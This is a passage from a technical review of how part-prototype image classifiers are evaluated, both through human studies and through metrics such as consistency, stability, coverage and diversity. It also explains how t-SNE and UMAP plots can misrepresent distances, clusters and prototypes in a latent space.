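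In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four species side by side and had to choose the correct species. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing, although Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the models had classified correctly. Difficulty reading decision trees probably does not explain the low ProtoTree score, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

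Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant correlation either. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. If most scores are that close together, they leave little variation for the ratings to correlate with. The 0.06 correlation suggests that a reader can learn little about visible resemblance from the score, though it doesn't show that every match looks wrong.

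### Choosing between pairs

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili criticise this design in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (2023). They argue that people use rating scales differently and that a rectangle around a match can include much that the model did not use. In their own study, people mostly chose between alternatives, and an outline marked the area where the heatmap exceeded 70%.

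They compared six part-prototype models and ACE, a method that finds recurring image segments without training a prototype classifier. The images showed birds, cars and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Workers on Mechanical Turk had to answer all seven qualifying questions correctly before judging batches of ten pairs, two of which were attention checks. Three people judged each batch in the first task. The paper reports the number of judgements but not the total number of people.

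- **Prototypes.** People chose the more interpretable of two prototypes from different models (1,104 pairs). In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none" (1,304 pairs).
- **Matches.** People saw two prototypes, each beside the region it had matched in a new image, and chose the match that was conceptually closer (1,156 comparisons). A second version again allowed "both" and "none" (1,984 comparisons).
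- **Decisions.** People saw a model's ten most active prototypes for an image, with their matches, relative strengths and class numbers, and guessed which class the model had chosen (607 sets).

The table uses the versions with "both" and "none", which show how often people found a prototype or match acceptable. Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes are made of movable pieces, and SPARROW adds losses meant to keep prototypes narrow and distinct.

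| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People also preferred TesNet in the forced choices, choosing its prototypes in 73.3% of comparisons and its matches in 71.9%. But they found even its matches acceptable less than half the time. The usual explanation has the form "this looks like that", and people often found the prototype clear without agreeing that the image patch looked like it. In the first task, people were also told to judge whether a patch showed an identifying part of the subject. A bird's head meets this criterion whether the model responds to its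 colour, its outline or something else.

The high figures for decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten most active prototypes alone led to the model's original decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird photographs. Participants could also see the class numbers and strengths, so they could have guessed well by adding up the strengths for each class without looking at the pictures. The result shows that people can follow the scoring rule, but not that they recognise the prototypes.

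### Seven prototypes for seven classes

While preparing these experiments, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that some models could classify well with only one prototype per class. On the ImageNet subset, where guessing would give about 14% accuracy, TesNet reached about 88% with seven prototypes, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The main experiments required at least 90% accuracy on this subset, so the ratings in the table presumably don't include this seven-prototype network.

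Davoodi and colleagues explain the result by noting that part-prototype networks are discriminative models, which only need to tell the classes apart. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the fox prototype and at most 0.2 with the other six. The network can classify the photograph correctly even though the angle between the photograph's vector and the fox prototype is about 73 degrees. The explanation would show the fox prototype as the best match, and a reader would naturally assume that the photograph resembles it.

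Another possible explanation is that training moved a fox's face in one photograph and its tail in another close to the same prototype. The match would then be close in the latent space but look wrong. Measuring the latent distances would help decide between the two explanations. In both cases, high accuracy with one prototype per class doesn't show that the class has one typical appearance.

The example is a single network on an easy set of classes, with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, but it illustrates a trade-off. A person can keep seven prototypes in mind and so understand the whole model, whereas a larger set is more likely to contain a prototype that resembles a given image. Davoodi and colleagues expect diminishing returns as sets grow, because some prototypes will be duplicates, and suggest monitoring the number of unique prototypes along with human judgements.

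### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested recognition more strictly by asking questions with right and wrong answers. They showed 120 people prototypes from three methods and asked which of four regions in a new image each prototype matched. Their method learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels from the vectors of a frozen encoder, and assigns each location in an image to exactly one of them. People chose the right region 69% of the time for this method, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, which relies on an encoder trained with language, compared with 25% expected by chance. They also rated the new method's prototypes the most consistent.

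This is good evidence that people can often predict where a prototype will match. It doesn't show that they know why it matches there, or that a classifier should rely on the prototype. Pardyl and colleagues warn that visually coherent prototypes may encode spurious correlations.

In *ProDG* (2026), people rated how closely generated prototypes resembled an input image and how well the prototypes fitted together. They also chose which of the explanations better matched an image, and on ImageNet they were right more often than chance. The choice task is more informative than the ratings because someone can give a high rating without understanding the prototypes.

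Other studies asked people to correct prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 participants checked whether prototypes mixed several concepts, chose how to split them and judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent. The study treats inconsistency in natural images as subjective, since one person might accept a prototype for "head" while another might want separate prototypes for the beak and the eye. People who have just chosen a split may judge its result generously.

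*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* asked crowd workers to remove prototypes that focused on coloured patches, a shortcut in the training images. The researchers considered 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes clearly affected. They rejected 20 submissions because the workers had found two or fewer of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from images without a patch. This rule excludes careless workers but also careful ones who failed to see the problem, so the remaining submissions can't show how easy the shortcut was to spot.

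### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced the two most common automatic scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They use the bird photographs, which have marked points for 15 body parts. For each prototype and each test image of its class, they find the peak of the enlarged heatmap, draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around it and record which marked points lie inside.

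A prototype counts as consistent if the same part is in its box in at least 80% of the images. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. Suppose a species has ten test images and two prototypes:

| | Images with the beak in the box | Images with the wing in the box | Largest share | Consistent? | Same parts after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 9 | 0 | 90% | Yes | 8 of 10 images |
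| Prototype B | 5 | 4 | 50% | No | 6 of 10 images |

One of the two prototypes passes, so the consistency score is 50%. For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add noise to each image and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The stability score here is the average of 80% and 60%, which is 70%.

With a ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPNet scored 15.1% for consistency and 53.8% for stability, while TesNet scored 53.3% and 65.4%. Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency never exceeded 31.6%, so most of its prototypes didn't stay on one part. However, scores from different papers are hard to compare, and in Jia and colleagues' comparison ProtoPNet had a consistency of 56.0.

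Because the beak, eye and forehead are close together, a prototype that matches the beak in some images and the forehead in others can still count as consistent if the eye is always in its box. The annotation marks only one point on the wing, so a prototype that always matches the wing can count as inconsistent if it matches different places along it. For the stability score, an image counts as unstable if noise shifts the box slightly and leaves out the forehead, even though the prototype is still on the head. *Tell me why* (2025) instead calculates both scores on FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic birds with precise annotations for five parts.

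### Twenty-two metrics

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 metrics, 13 of them new. They trained the models on images of birds, images of cars and two animal datasets. PIP-Net did best overall, with prototypes that were clearly separated in the image and hardly moved when brightness, blur or compression changed. It was also the most accurate on birds, at 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool.

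But consistency was low for all three models. Nauta and colleagues found that the ten training patches closest to a PIP-Net prototype usually show the same body part. Schlinge and colleagues found that across the whole test set, a prototype typically covered several parts. A few well-chosen pictures can therefore make a prototype look clearer than it is. Schlinge and colleagues' models were also 5 to 10 points less accurate than those in the original papers, and their PIP-Net used a coarser grid, so better training might have improved the scores.

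The formula may also partly explain the low scores. Schlinge and colleagues record the share of images in which each part falls inside a prototype's box, and average these shares over the parts. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always marks only the beak scores 1/15, or about 7%, while one whose box always contains the entire bird scores 100%. If it includes only parts that the prototype has marked at least once, a single mistake can lower the score sharply. A prototype that marks the beak in 29 of 30 images and the foot in the other would score (29/30 + 1/30)/2, or 50%, although Huang and colleagues would count it as consistent.

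Another metric, the number of prototypes active in an image, could make ProtoPNet seem harder to interpret than it is. On an average bird photograph, 1,348 of its 2,000 prototypes had a similarity score of at least a tenth of the highest one, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. But 99.3% of the weights in ProtoPNet's final layer were practically zero, so an average of about 14 prototypes influence each species' score. Most of the 1,348 active prototypes therefore have practically no effect on the predicted species' score.

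### Coverage and diversity

The consistency score doesn't penalise duplicates, so ten copies of a reliable beak prototype would score 100%. Lin and Wright designed the coverage and diversity scores to detect such duplicates. They assign a prototype to a body part if the prototype's active region covers more than 20% of that part.

Coverage is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part, and recall, the share of parts that have at least one prototype. Suppose eight of ten prototypes are assigned to parts of a bird, and six of the bird's 15 parts have at least one prototype. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4, so coverage is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53.

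Diversity is 1 minus the average of overlap and imbalance. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. If a simplified bird has four parts and all eight prototypes are on the wing, the Gini coefficient is 0.75. If the prototypes' regions also overlap by 60%, diversity is 1 - (0.6 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.33. With two prototypes on each part and no overlap, diversity would be 1.

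Lin and Wright use these scores to evaluate their own model, DAPL. It has ten attention heads, each of which can learn to combine information from different places in the image. Each class has ten prototypes, each tied to a different head. Lin and Wright compare DAPL with other models, including ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes from different classes.

| Model | Coverage | Diversity | Accuracy |
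|---|---|---|---|
| DAPL with a penalty on the background | 0.596 | 0.427 | 81.69% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 | 74.40% |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 | 81.57% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 | 76.13% |
| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 | 76.68% |

PixPNet has the highest diversity but the lowest coverage, so neither score is enough alone, and even both together can be misleading. For example, a model could have ten identical prototypes whose active regions cover the whole bird. Each prototype would be assigned to every part, so coverage would be 1. The overlap would also be 1, but the imbalance would be 0 because every part has ten prototypes, so diversity would be 0.5. Both scores would be higher than those of any model in the table, even though the duplicate prototypes are useless.

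### High scores for useless prototypes

None of the four scores depends on how a prototype affects the classification, so a prototype with a weight of zero counts as much as one that determines the outcome. The scores are mainly a substitute for human recognition, on the assumption that people will understand a prototype if it stays on one body part. But a prototype could activate on the head every time because of blur or compression there, and anyone who took it to represent the shape of the head would be wrong.

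Consistency can also provide some evidence of structure, because the usual models never see the part annotations during training. However, it needs a baseline. The box covers about a tenth of a standard 224-by-224-pixel photograph. If the photographs are cropped to the bird, the box of a prototype that always matches the centre, regardless of what is there, may often contain the same part, and the prototype would also be perfectly stable. Scoring boxes at fixed positions would provide this baseline by showing how much of a model's result comes from the typical layout of the photographs.

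High scores are less surprising when training aims for them. PIP-Net is trained to give altered copies of an image the same prototypes, and it had the highest stability in Carretero and colleagues' comparison. Similarly, DAPL's diversity score rose from 0.277 to 0.427 when Lin and Wright penalised activity in the background. These changes may well be improvements, but the scores can't independently confirm that people understand the prototypes better.

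*This Looks Better than That* (2024) goes further by optimising the average of consistency, stability and a new sparsity score, either alone or together with accuracy. Sparsity is highest when each class has just one prototype, so TesNet with seven prototypes would have ideal sparsity, even though its matches looked nothing like what they were supposed to resemble.

### Whether the scores agree with people

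Five models appear in both Huang and colleagues' tests and Davoodi and colleagues' study. With all five encoders, their order from highest to lowest consistency is TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The rank correlation between this order and the human judgements, which would be 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite ones, is 0 for how often people accepted the prototypes and 0.5 for how often they accepted the matches. With only five models, neither value is precise, and the two studies used different encoders and images.

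The disagreement is clearest for ProtoTree, whose prototypes had the lowest consistency even though people found 89.6% of them acceptable, a higher share than for any other model except TesNet. The two results are compatible because people judged the prototype's own picture, while consistency depends on where the prototype matches in new images. ProtoTree's enlarged heatmaps are particularly unreliable, so some of its prototypes may have failed because the box was in the wrong place.

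The comparison by Pardyl and colleagues also gives mixed results. A purity score on the bird photographs ranks their method first, PIP-Net second and CFM last, the same order as people's success at finding the matching regions. A consistency score on another collection, PartImageNet, ranks CFM ahead of PIP-Net. Even the choice between two similar automatic scores can therefore determine whether automatic scoring appears to agree with people.

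Huang and colleagues found that consistency and stability scores tend to rise with accuracy, and suggest that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. But the scores don't depend on accuracy alone. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between prototypes and the rule that keeps only each prototype's best match, both scores fell markedly while accuracy hardly changed.

A better test would compare scores with human judgements for individual prototypes within a single model. If consistency measures recognition, people should be better at predicting where a consistent prototype will match in a new image. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers rarely run studies with domain experts because of the cost and effort. But a first test could use crowd workers, and one of Kim and colleagues' experiments with 50 workers cost only $70.

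## What UMAP and t-SNE plots can and cannot show

Papers on prototypes often include a plot of the latent space in which each image is a dot coloured by class and the prototypes are marked. Most of these plots are made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, but neither is designed to keep distances in proportion, which matters for almost any conclusion about prototypes.

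### How t-SNE places the dots

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe the method as follows:

1. For each vector xᵢ, t-SNE gives every other vector xⱼ a weight proportional to exp(-|xⱼ - xᵢ|²/2σᵢ²), then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.
2. It chooses the width σᵢ separately for each vector, so that the weights always spread over roughly the same number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity. A perplexity of 30 is the spread of 30 equally weighted neighbours.
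3. For each pair, it averages the two weights and divides by the number of vectors. The result is Pᵢⱼ.
4. On the page, two dots yᵢ and yⱼ have the similarity 1/(1 + |yᵢ - yⱼ|²). Dividing by the total over all pairs gives Qᵢⱼ.
5. Gradient descent moves the dots to lower the sum of Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ), which is 0 when the two sets of numbers agree.

Each step pulls two dots together if Pᵢⱼ is larger than Qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart if it is smaller. The loss has many local minima, so the plot depends on the starting positions as well as the perplexity.

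### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

Bergam and colleagues' main result is that adding a constant to every squared distance between the input vectors does not change t-SNE's output.

Two pairs of points can be placed in three dimensions so that the distance is 1 within each pair and 3 between any two points from different pairs. If each pair is treated as a cluster, the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, is (3 - 1)/3, or 0.67. For each point, t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 assigns a weight of 0.77 to the other point in its pair and 0.11 to each of the remaining two.

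If we now add 99 to every squared distance, 1 and 9 become 100 and 108. The distances are then 10 and about 10.39, and the silhouette score falls to 0.39/10.39, or about 0.04. The four points are now almost equally far apart. But in step 1, every weight is multiplied by the same factor, exp(-99/(2σᵢ²)), which cancels when t-SNE divides by the total, so the weights are still 0.77 and 0.11. The later steps use nothing else from the data, so the plot is the same.

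That plot looks more clustered than either dataset. The best layout puts the two points of each pair at the same spot and places the pairs about 2.4 apart. This reproduces every Pᵢⱼ exactly and has a silhouette score of 1.

Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors" of this kind, with the same possible plots and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to 0. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was hard to distinguish from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The plot correctly shows which cells are nearest neighbours, but not how much closer they are than other cells.

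Tiny changes in the distances between points can also greatly change a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different plots. The researchers designed the changes to produce these plots, so ordinary noise would rarely produce such orderly shapes.

However, noise can shift distances much as in the example. Independent noise with a variance of 0.1 in each of 512 dimensions adds about 102 to the average squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such a shift may be useful because it helps filter out the noise. A plot can then show two real groups that noise would otherwise hide, but it can't show whether they are far apart or barely distinguishable. Many people first reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which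 keeps the directions of greatest variance. The exact equality no longer holds after this step, but in tests that included it, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

### How UMAP places the dots

UMAP also starts from neighbour weights, but it ignores all vectors except the nearest few. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, set out the procedure:

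1. UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each vector. The default for k, a setting called n_neighbors, is 15.
2. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight exp(-(d - d₁)/σ), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σ for each vector so that its weights sum to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours.
3. If two vectors give each other the weights a and b, the weight of the link between them is a + b - ab.
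4. On the page, the similarity of two dots falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The setting min_dist controls how tightly dots can pack.
5. UMAP repeatedly picks a link, with a probability given by its weight, and pulls its two dots together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen dots, five by default.

UMAP's inventors described this as minimising a cross-entropy that is lowest when the similarities on the page match the link weights. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated what the random sampling in step 5 really minimises, and the repulsion turned out to be far weaker than intended. For a link of weight μ, the repulsion should have a weight of 1 - μ, which is 1 for the great majority of pairs because they aren't linked at all. In practice it is

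r = (dᵢ + dⱼ)m/2n

where dᵢ is the sum of the link weights at vector i, m is the number of random dots per pull and n is the number of vectors. With 10,000 vectors and the default settings, r is about 0.002.

The similarity that UMAP in effect aims for is μ/(μ + r). This is 0.98 for a weak link with a weight of 0.1, 0.998 for the strongest possible link, and 0 for two vectors without a link. It therefore depends almost entirely on whether two vectors are neighbours, and hardly at all on how close they are. To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the weights for a dataset of worm cells, so that the farthest of each cell's 30 neighbours counted most. The plot looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

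The strong attraction also distorts shapes. In another experiment, they sampled 1,000 points evenly from a flat ring, which is already two-dimensional, and started UMAP from the points' original positions. UMAP still squeezed the ring's band almost to a line. Similarly, a class of handwritten 6s that varies in both slant and thickness could look as if it varied in only one respect.

UMAP has its own version of the impostor problem, because step 2 subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. In the earlier example of two pairs of points, adding 99 to every unsquared distance changes the distances 1 and 3 to 100 and 102, and the silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.02. UMAP's weights stay the same, because the distances after subtraction are still 0 and 2. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the weights unchanged, because σ scales by the same factor.

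Adding a constant to the squared distances changes UMAP's weights somewhat, but every vector keeps the same neighbours. The exact weights matter little, so the plot should stay similar. Bergam and colleagues found that the plots of the blood cells and their impostor were similar, although the clusters were in different positions.

### Collapse is invisible

Neither method can show how far a class has collapsed. Suppose that each image's 15 nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, and that every class then shrinks a thousandfold towards its centre while the centres stay where they are. In UMAP's step 2, d and d₁ become a thousand times smaller and σ shrinks by the same factor, so all the weights stay the same. t-SNE adjusts its widths in a similar way. Its weights for images of other classes fall, but if they were already close to 0, the plot hardly changes.

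Plots from before and after neural collapse could therefore look alike. A plot can also show a difference that doesn't exist in the latent space, so one class forming a smaller or denser island than another isn't evidence that its vectors lie closer together.

Plotting one class by itself removes even the rough sense of scale that the other classes provide. In the earlier two-dimensional example, class A had subgroups two units apart, and shrinking them a thousandfold left them 0.002 apart. A plot of class A alone would still fill the page and could show two well-separated clusters. The groups would be real, but the plot would look the same whether the classifier kept them far apart or nearly merged them.

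### Prototypes that look central

A prototype far from all the data may appear to be in the middle of it. In t-SNE, the weights that a vector gives to others sum to 1 however distant they are, so even a distant prototype is pulled strongly towards some other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large plot, the gap between one dot and all the others can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or about 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In their experiments, this ratio seldom exceeded 0.2.

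UMAP has the same weakness because it gives a point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, even if that neighbour is very far away. In the tests, t-SNE often put outliers at the edge of a cluster, and UMAP was more likely to put them inside. Bergam and colleagues also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original 30 dimensions, and PCA kept most of them apart from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them in.

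A researcher can also plot the images first and add the prototypes afterwards. Standard t-SNE has no rule for adding them, but the usual UMAP software does. It finds each prototype's nearest neighbours among the images, starts the prototype's dot at a weighted average of their positions on the plot, and then adjusts it while the other dots stay fixed. Because the dot starts at an average, even a prototype far from every image starts out among its neighbours' dots. Gautam and colleagues found many prototypes in a version of ProtoPNet that were not the nearest prototype to any training image. Some of these might still look representative on such a plot.

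Prototypes that really are central can cause a different problem, because adding one to the data can change the neighbour weights of its whole class. Suppose the images of a class vary independently in D dimensions, with a variance of v in each. The average squared distance between two images is then 2Dv, but between an image and the class mean it is only about Dv. With many dimensions, this makes the mean the nearest neighbour of almost every image.

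Bergam and colleagues used this effect as an attack. They drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate groups. After they added a single point at the overall mean, the plot no longer showed the two groups. In a second test, they used 2,225 news articles about five topics and added 220 artificial points, each the average of a k-means centre and ten random articles. This halved the silhouette score of the topics in the plot, while adding 1,100 distant outliers did not.

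The harmful points are similar to prototypes, which are often class means or k-means centres. If a class has two subgroups, a single prototype at the class mean might hide them in the plot. Adding a single point changed UMAP plots less than t-SNE plots. With either method, it is easy to plot the images with and without the prototypes and compare the results.

### Labels as an input

UMAP also has a supervised mode that uses the class labels along with the vectors. By default, this mode multiplies the weight of any link between images with different labels by e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) and then rescales the weights. Links within a class then outweigh those between classes, so the classes move apart in the plot.

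If UMAP is given the class labels, it uses them to separate the classes, so the plot can't confirm that the latent space separates them. Even random labels may produce distinct coloured clusters. Rerunning UMAP with shuffled labels would show how much of the separation comes from giving it the labels. In ordinary UMAP, the labels only colour the dots, although the encoder has usually been trained on them.

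### A thousand clusters in a radio receiver

UMAP can also mislead when an algorithm, rather than a person, identifies the clusters. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined whether the internal activity of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals, falls into distinct types. This is similar to asking whether a class has several prototypes. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the others unassigned.

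Tuononen and colleagues clustered the output layer with and without first using UMAP to reduce the data to five dimensions. With UMAP, HDBSCAN found 1,176 clusters containing about 24,000 signals, and the clusters had no clear physical interpretation. Without UMAP, it found 139 clusters containing about 19,000 signals. These were easier to interpret, and some were at the low or high end of the signal-to-noise ratio (signal strength relative to background noise). The researchers suspect that UMAP split a continuous space into pieces.

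The contrast was larger in an earlier layer. With the same clustering settings, HDBSCAN found eight clusters without UMAP, one of which held 33,063 signals, and 1,014 clusters after UMAP reduced the data to five dimensions. The number of clusters with UMAP also changed erratically with the minimum cluster size, from 579 at a minimum of 7 to 2 at 9 and 236 at 11. Without UMAP, it fell from 10 to 6 to 2. HDBSCAN's selection rule must be partly responsible for these jumps, but a researcher who had tried only one of these settings with UMAP could have reported 2 clusters or 579.

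A two-dimensional UMAP plot of the earlier layer in the same study is a good example of a useful plot. It showed a continuous band, and when Tuononen and colleagues coloured the dots by signal-to-noise ratio, the colour changed smoothly along it. This makes physical sense, since conventional receivers also adjust gradually as noise increases, and it agrees with the failure to find stable clusters. The band's shape was less certain. One way of preparing the data gave a single path, and another gave two paths that met where the noise was strongest.

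### Some neighbourhoods don't fit on a page

No method could remove all of these distortions. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies how many dimensions are needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. It requires all neighbours to be less than some distance r apart and all non-neighbours to be at least αr apart. If α is 1, a reader could identify every pair of neighbours by checking whether the two points are less than r apart.

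One of their examples is a star, in which a central point is a neighbour of all the others but no two of the others are neighbours. A prototype surrounded by six very different images would have this structure. If neighbours are points less than r apart, a two-dimensional plot can't show it, because two of the six images must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the prototype, which puts them less than r apart. In a 40-dimensional latent space, 40 images can each lie 0.9r from the prototype along a different axis, which puts any two of them about 1.27r apart. A plot of such a class must therefore either place some images too far from the prototype or show unrelated images as neighbours.

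Snoeck and colleagues prove that for nearly all patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the pattern grows at least in proportion to log n. It grows a little more slowly for patterns in which each point has the same small number of neighbours. Clear clusters don't generally prevent this growth.

The theorem is less decisive for plots of ordinary size than it sounds. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each and an α of 1, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.6 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a two-dimensional plot. "Nearly all patterns" also refers to patterns chosen at random, and the neighbours in a trained latent space are far from random. The star is a more practical warning, because high-dimensional classes with a prototype at their mean tend to resemble a star.

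### What the plots preserve

The best defence of t-SNE is a theorem by Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), who proved that a particular version of t-SNE draws clusters as separate groups under certain conditions. In the informal summary in *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), the distances within each cluster must all be close to some common value, and the distances between clusters must all be much larger. Snoeck and colleagues point out that this doesn't conflict with their own result, since clusters can stay separate in the plot while the neighbourhoods inside them are scrambled.

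Strongly collapsed classes probably come close to meeting these conditions. If a t-SNE plot of such a network shows ten islands for ten digits, the islands reflect real clusters in the latent space, but the loss favours such clusters regardless of what the digits look like.

The theorem is less useful for subgroups within a class. Two plumages that shade into each other aren't well separated, and slants that vary continuously don't form compact groups. Saidi and colleagues cite studies in which t-SNE and UMAP broke connected regions into fragments, and others in which they failed to show clusters that were present. Although the theorem guarantees that certain clusters in the data will appear in the plot, it doesn't rule out the plot showing clusters that aren't in the data. Saidi and colleagues know of no significant theoretical guarantee for UMAP.

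In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used methods like t-SNE and UMAP to analyse data visually, including 75 that used t-SNE and 31 that used UMAP. The team sorted the papers' purposes into seven tasks and used earlier experiments to judge which tasks suit the two methods. The examples in the last column apply these tasks to prototypes.

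| Task | Suitable for t-SNE and UMAP? | Example of such a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | Yes | These images are near this prototype |
| Finding clusters | Yes | This class contains two groups |
| Finding outliers | Yes | This prototype is far from the data |
| Comparing distances between points | No | This image is twice as far from one prototype as from another |
| Judging how separate the classes are | No | Prototype training moved the classes apart |
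| Comparing distances between clusters | No | Similar species lie close together |
| Comparing the density of clusters | No | This class has collapsed more than that one |

The third row conflicts with what Bergam and colleagues found. For that row, Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which people identified outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The two results may concern different kinds of outlier, such as points between clusters and points far outside all of them. A prototype's actual distance is easy to compute, so there is little reason to rely on the plot.

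Many papers in the review also used the two methods for the unsuitable tasks, and 44% gave no reason for their choice. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who regularly make such plots, and three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. The popularity of these plots in papers on prototypes is therefore weak evidence that they suit the purpose.

### Checks in the original space

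Some problems can be detected before plotting. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) examines the neighbour weights that t-SNE and UMAP compute in their early steps. Its precision score is the share of a vector's total weight that goes to neighbours with the same label. Its recall score depends on how many of the vectors with that label are among the vector's neighbours. If the weights don't reflect an expected grouping, a layout based on them can't be relied on to show it. If the weights do reflect the grouping but the plot doesn't show it, the problem is in the layout.

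When this test is applied to prototypes, the labels must come from a source other than the prototypes, such as a record of each bird's sex that was not used in training. Labelling each image by its nearest prototype would make the test far too easy, even for data that contain no groups. For example, k-means with two clusters cuts a line of 1,000 evenly spaced points in half. If each point is linked to its 14 nearest neighbours, only the seven points on each side of the cut have any neighbours in the other half, so the average precision is 99.6%.

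Other claims need only a few distances from the latent space:

- To measure collapse, use the earlier ratio of variance within classes to variance between them.
- To find out whether a prototype is typical, compare its distance to the nearest images with the distances between those images.
- To test a proposed subgroup, check whether a linear classifier can recognise it in new images, as Yang and colleagues did with the groups that t-SNE had suggested.

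In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) show how much such checks add to a plot. They studied a small language model with 16 attention heads. For each token in its context, they computed one number per head, estimating how strongly that head promotes or suppresses the token as the continuation. In the UMAP plot, these 16-number vectors form a long, thin body, which they call the "rainbow serpent".

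The length of the body in the UMAP plot reflected structure in the original 16 dimensions, where PCA found 95% of the variance along a single direction at the end of training. The body also became thicker between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the model learned to continue sequences it had already seen in the text. Over the same period, the share of variance along the second direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4% for the tokens that complete such sequences.

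At step 9,000, a group of spaces and other spacing tokens formed a separate island, which stayed separate when Wang and colleagues raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125. They found that the tokens in the island all followed other spacing tokens. Averages of the original vectors confirmed that the heads respond differently as the number of preceding spaces grows. Three more models, trained from different random starting points, gave similar pictures overall. By the end of training the island had rejoined the main body, so someone who saw only the final plot would not have counted it as a cluster, although the difference between the tokens remained.

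The range of 45 to 125 neighbours worked for a plot with tens of thousands of tokens, but it would suit the bird photographs poorly because there are only about 59 per species. With 125 neighbours, more than half of each photograph's neighbours would have to come from other species. If two plumages of one species merged in the plot at that setting, a reader could conclude little about whether they differ. Settings of 5, 10 and 20 would be more sensible for the photographs.
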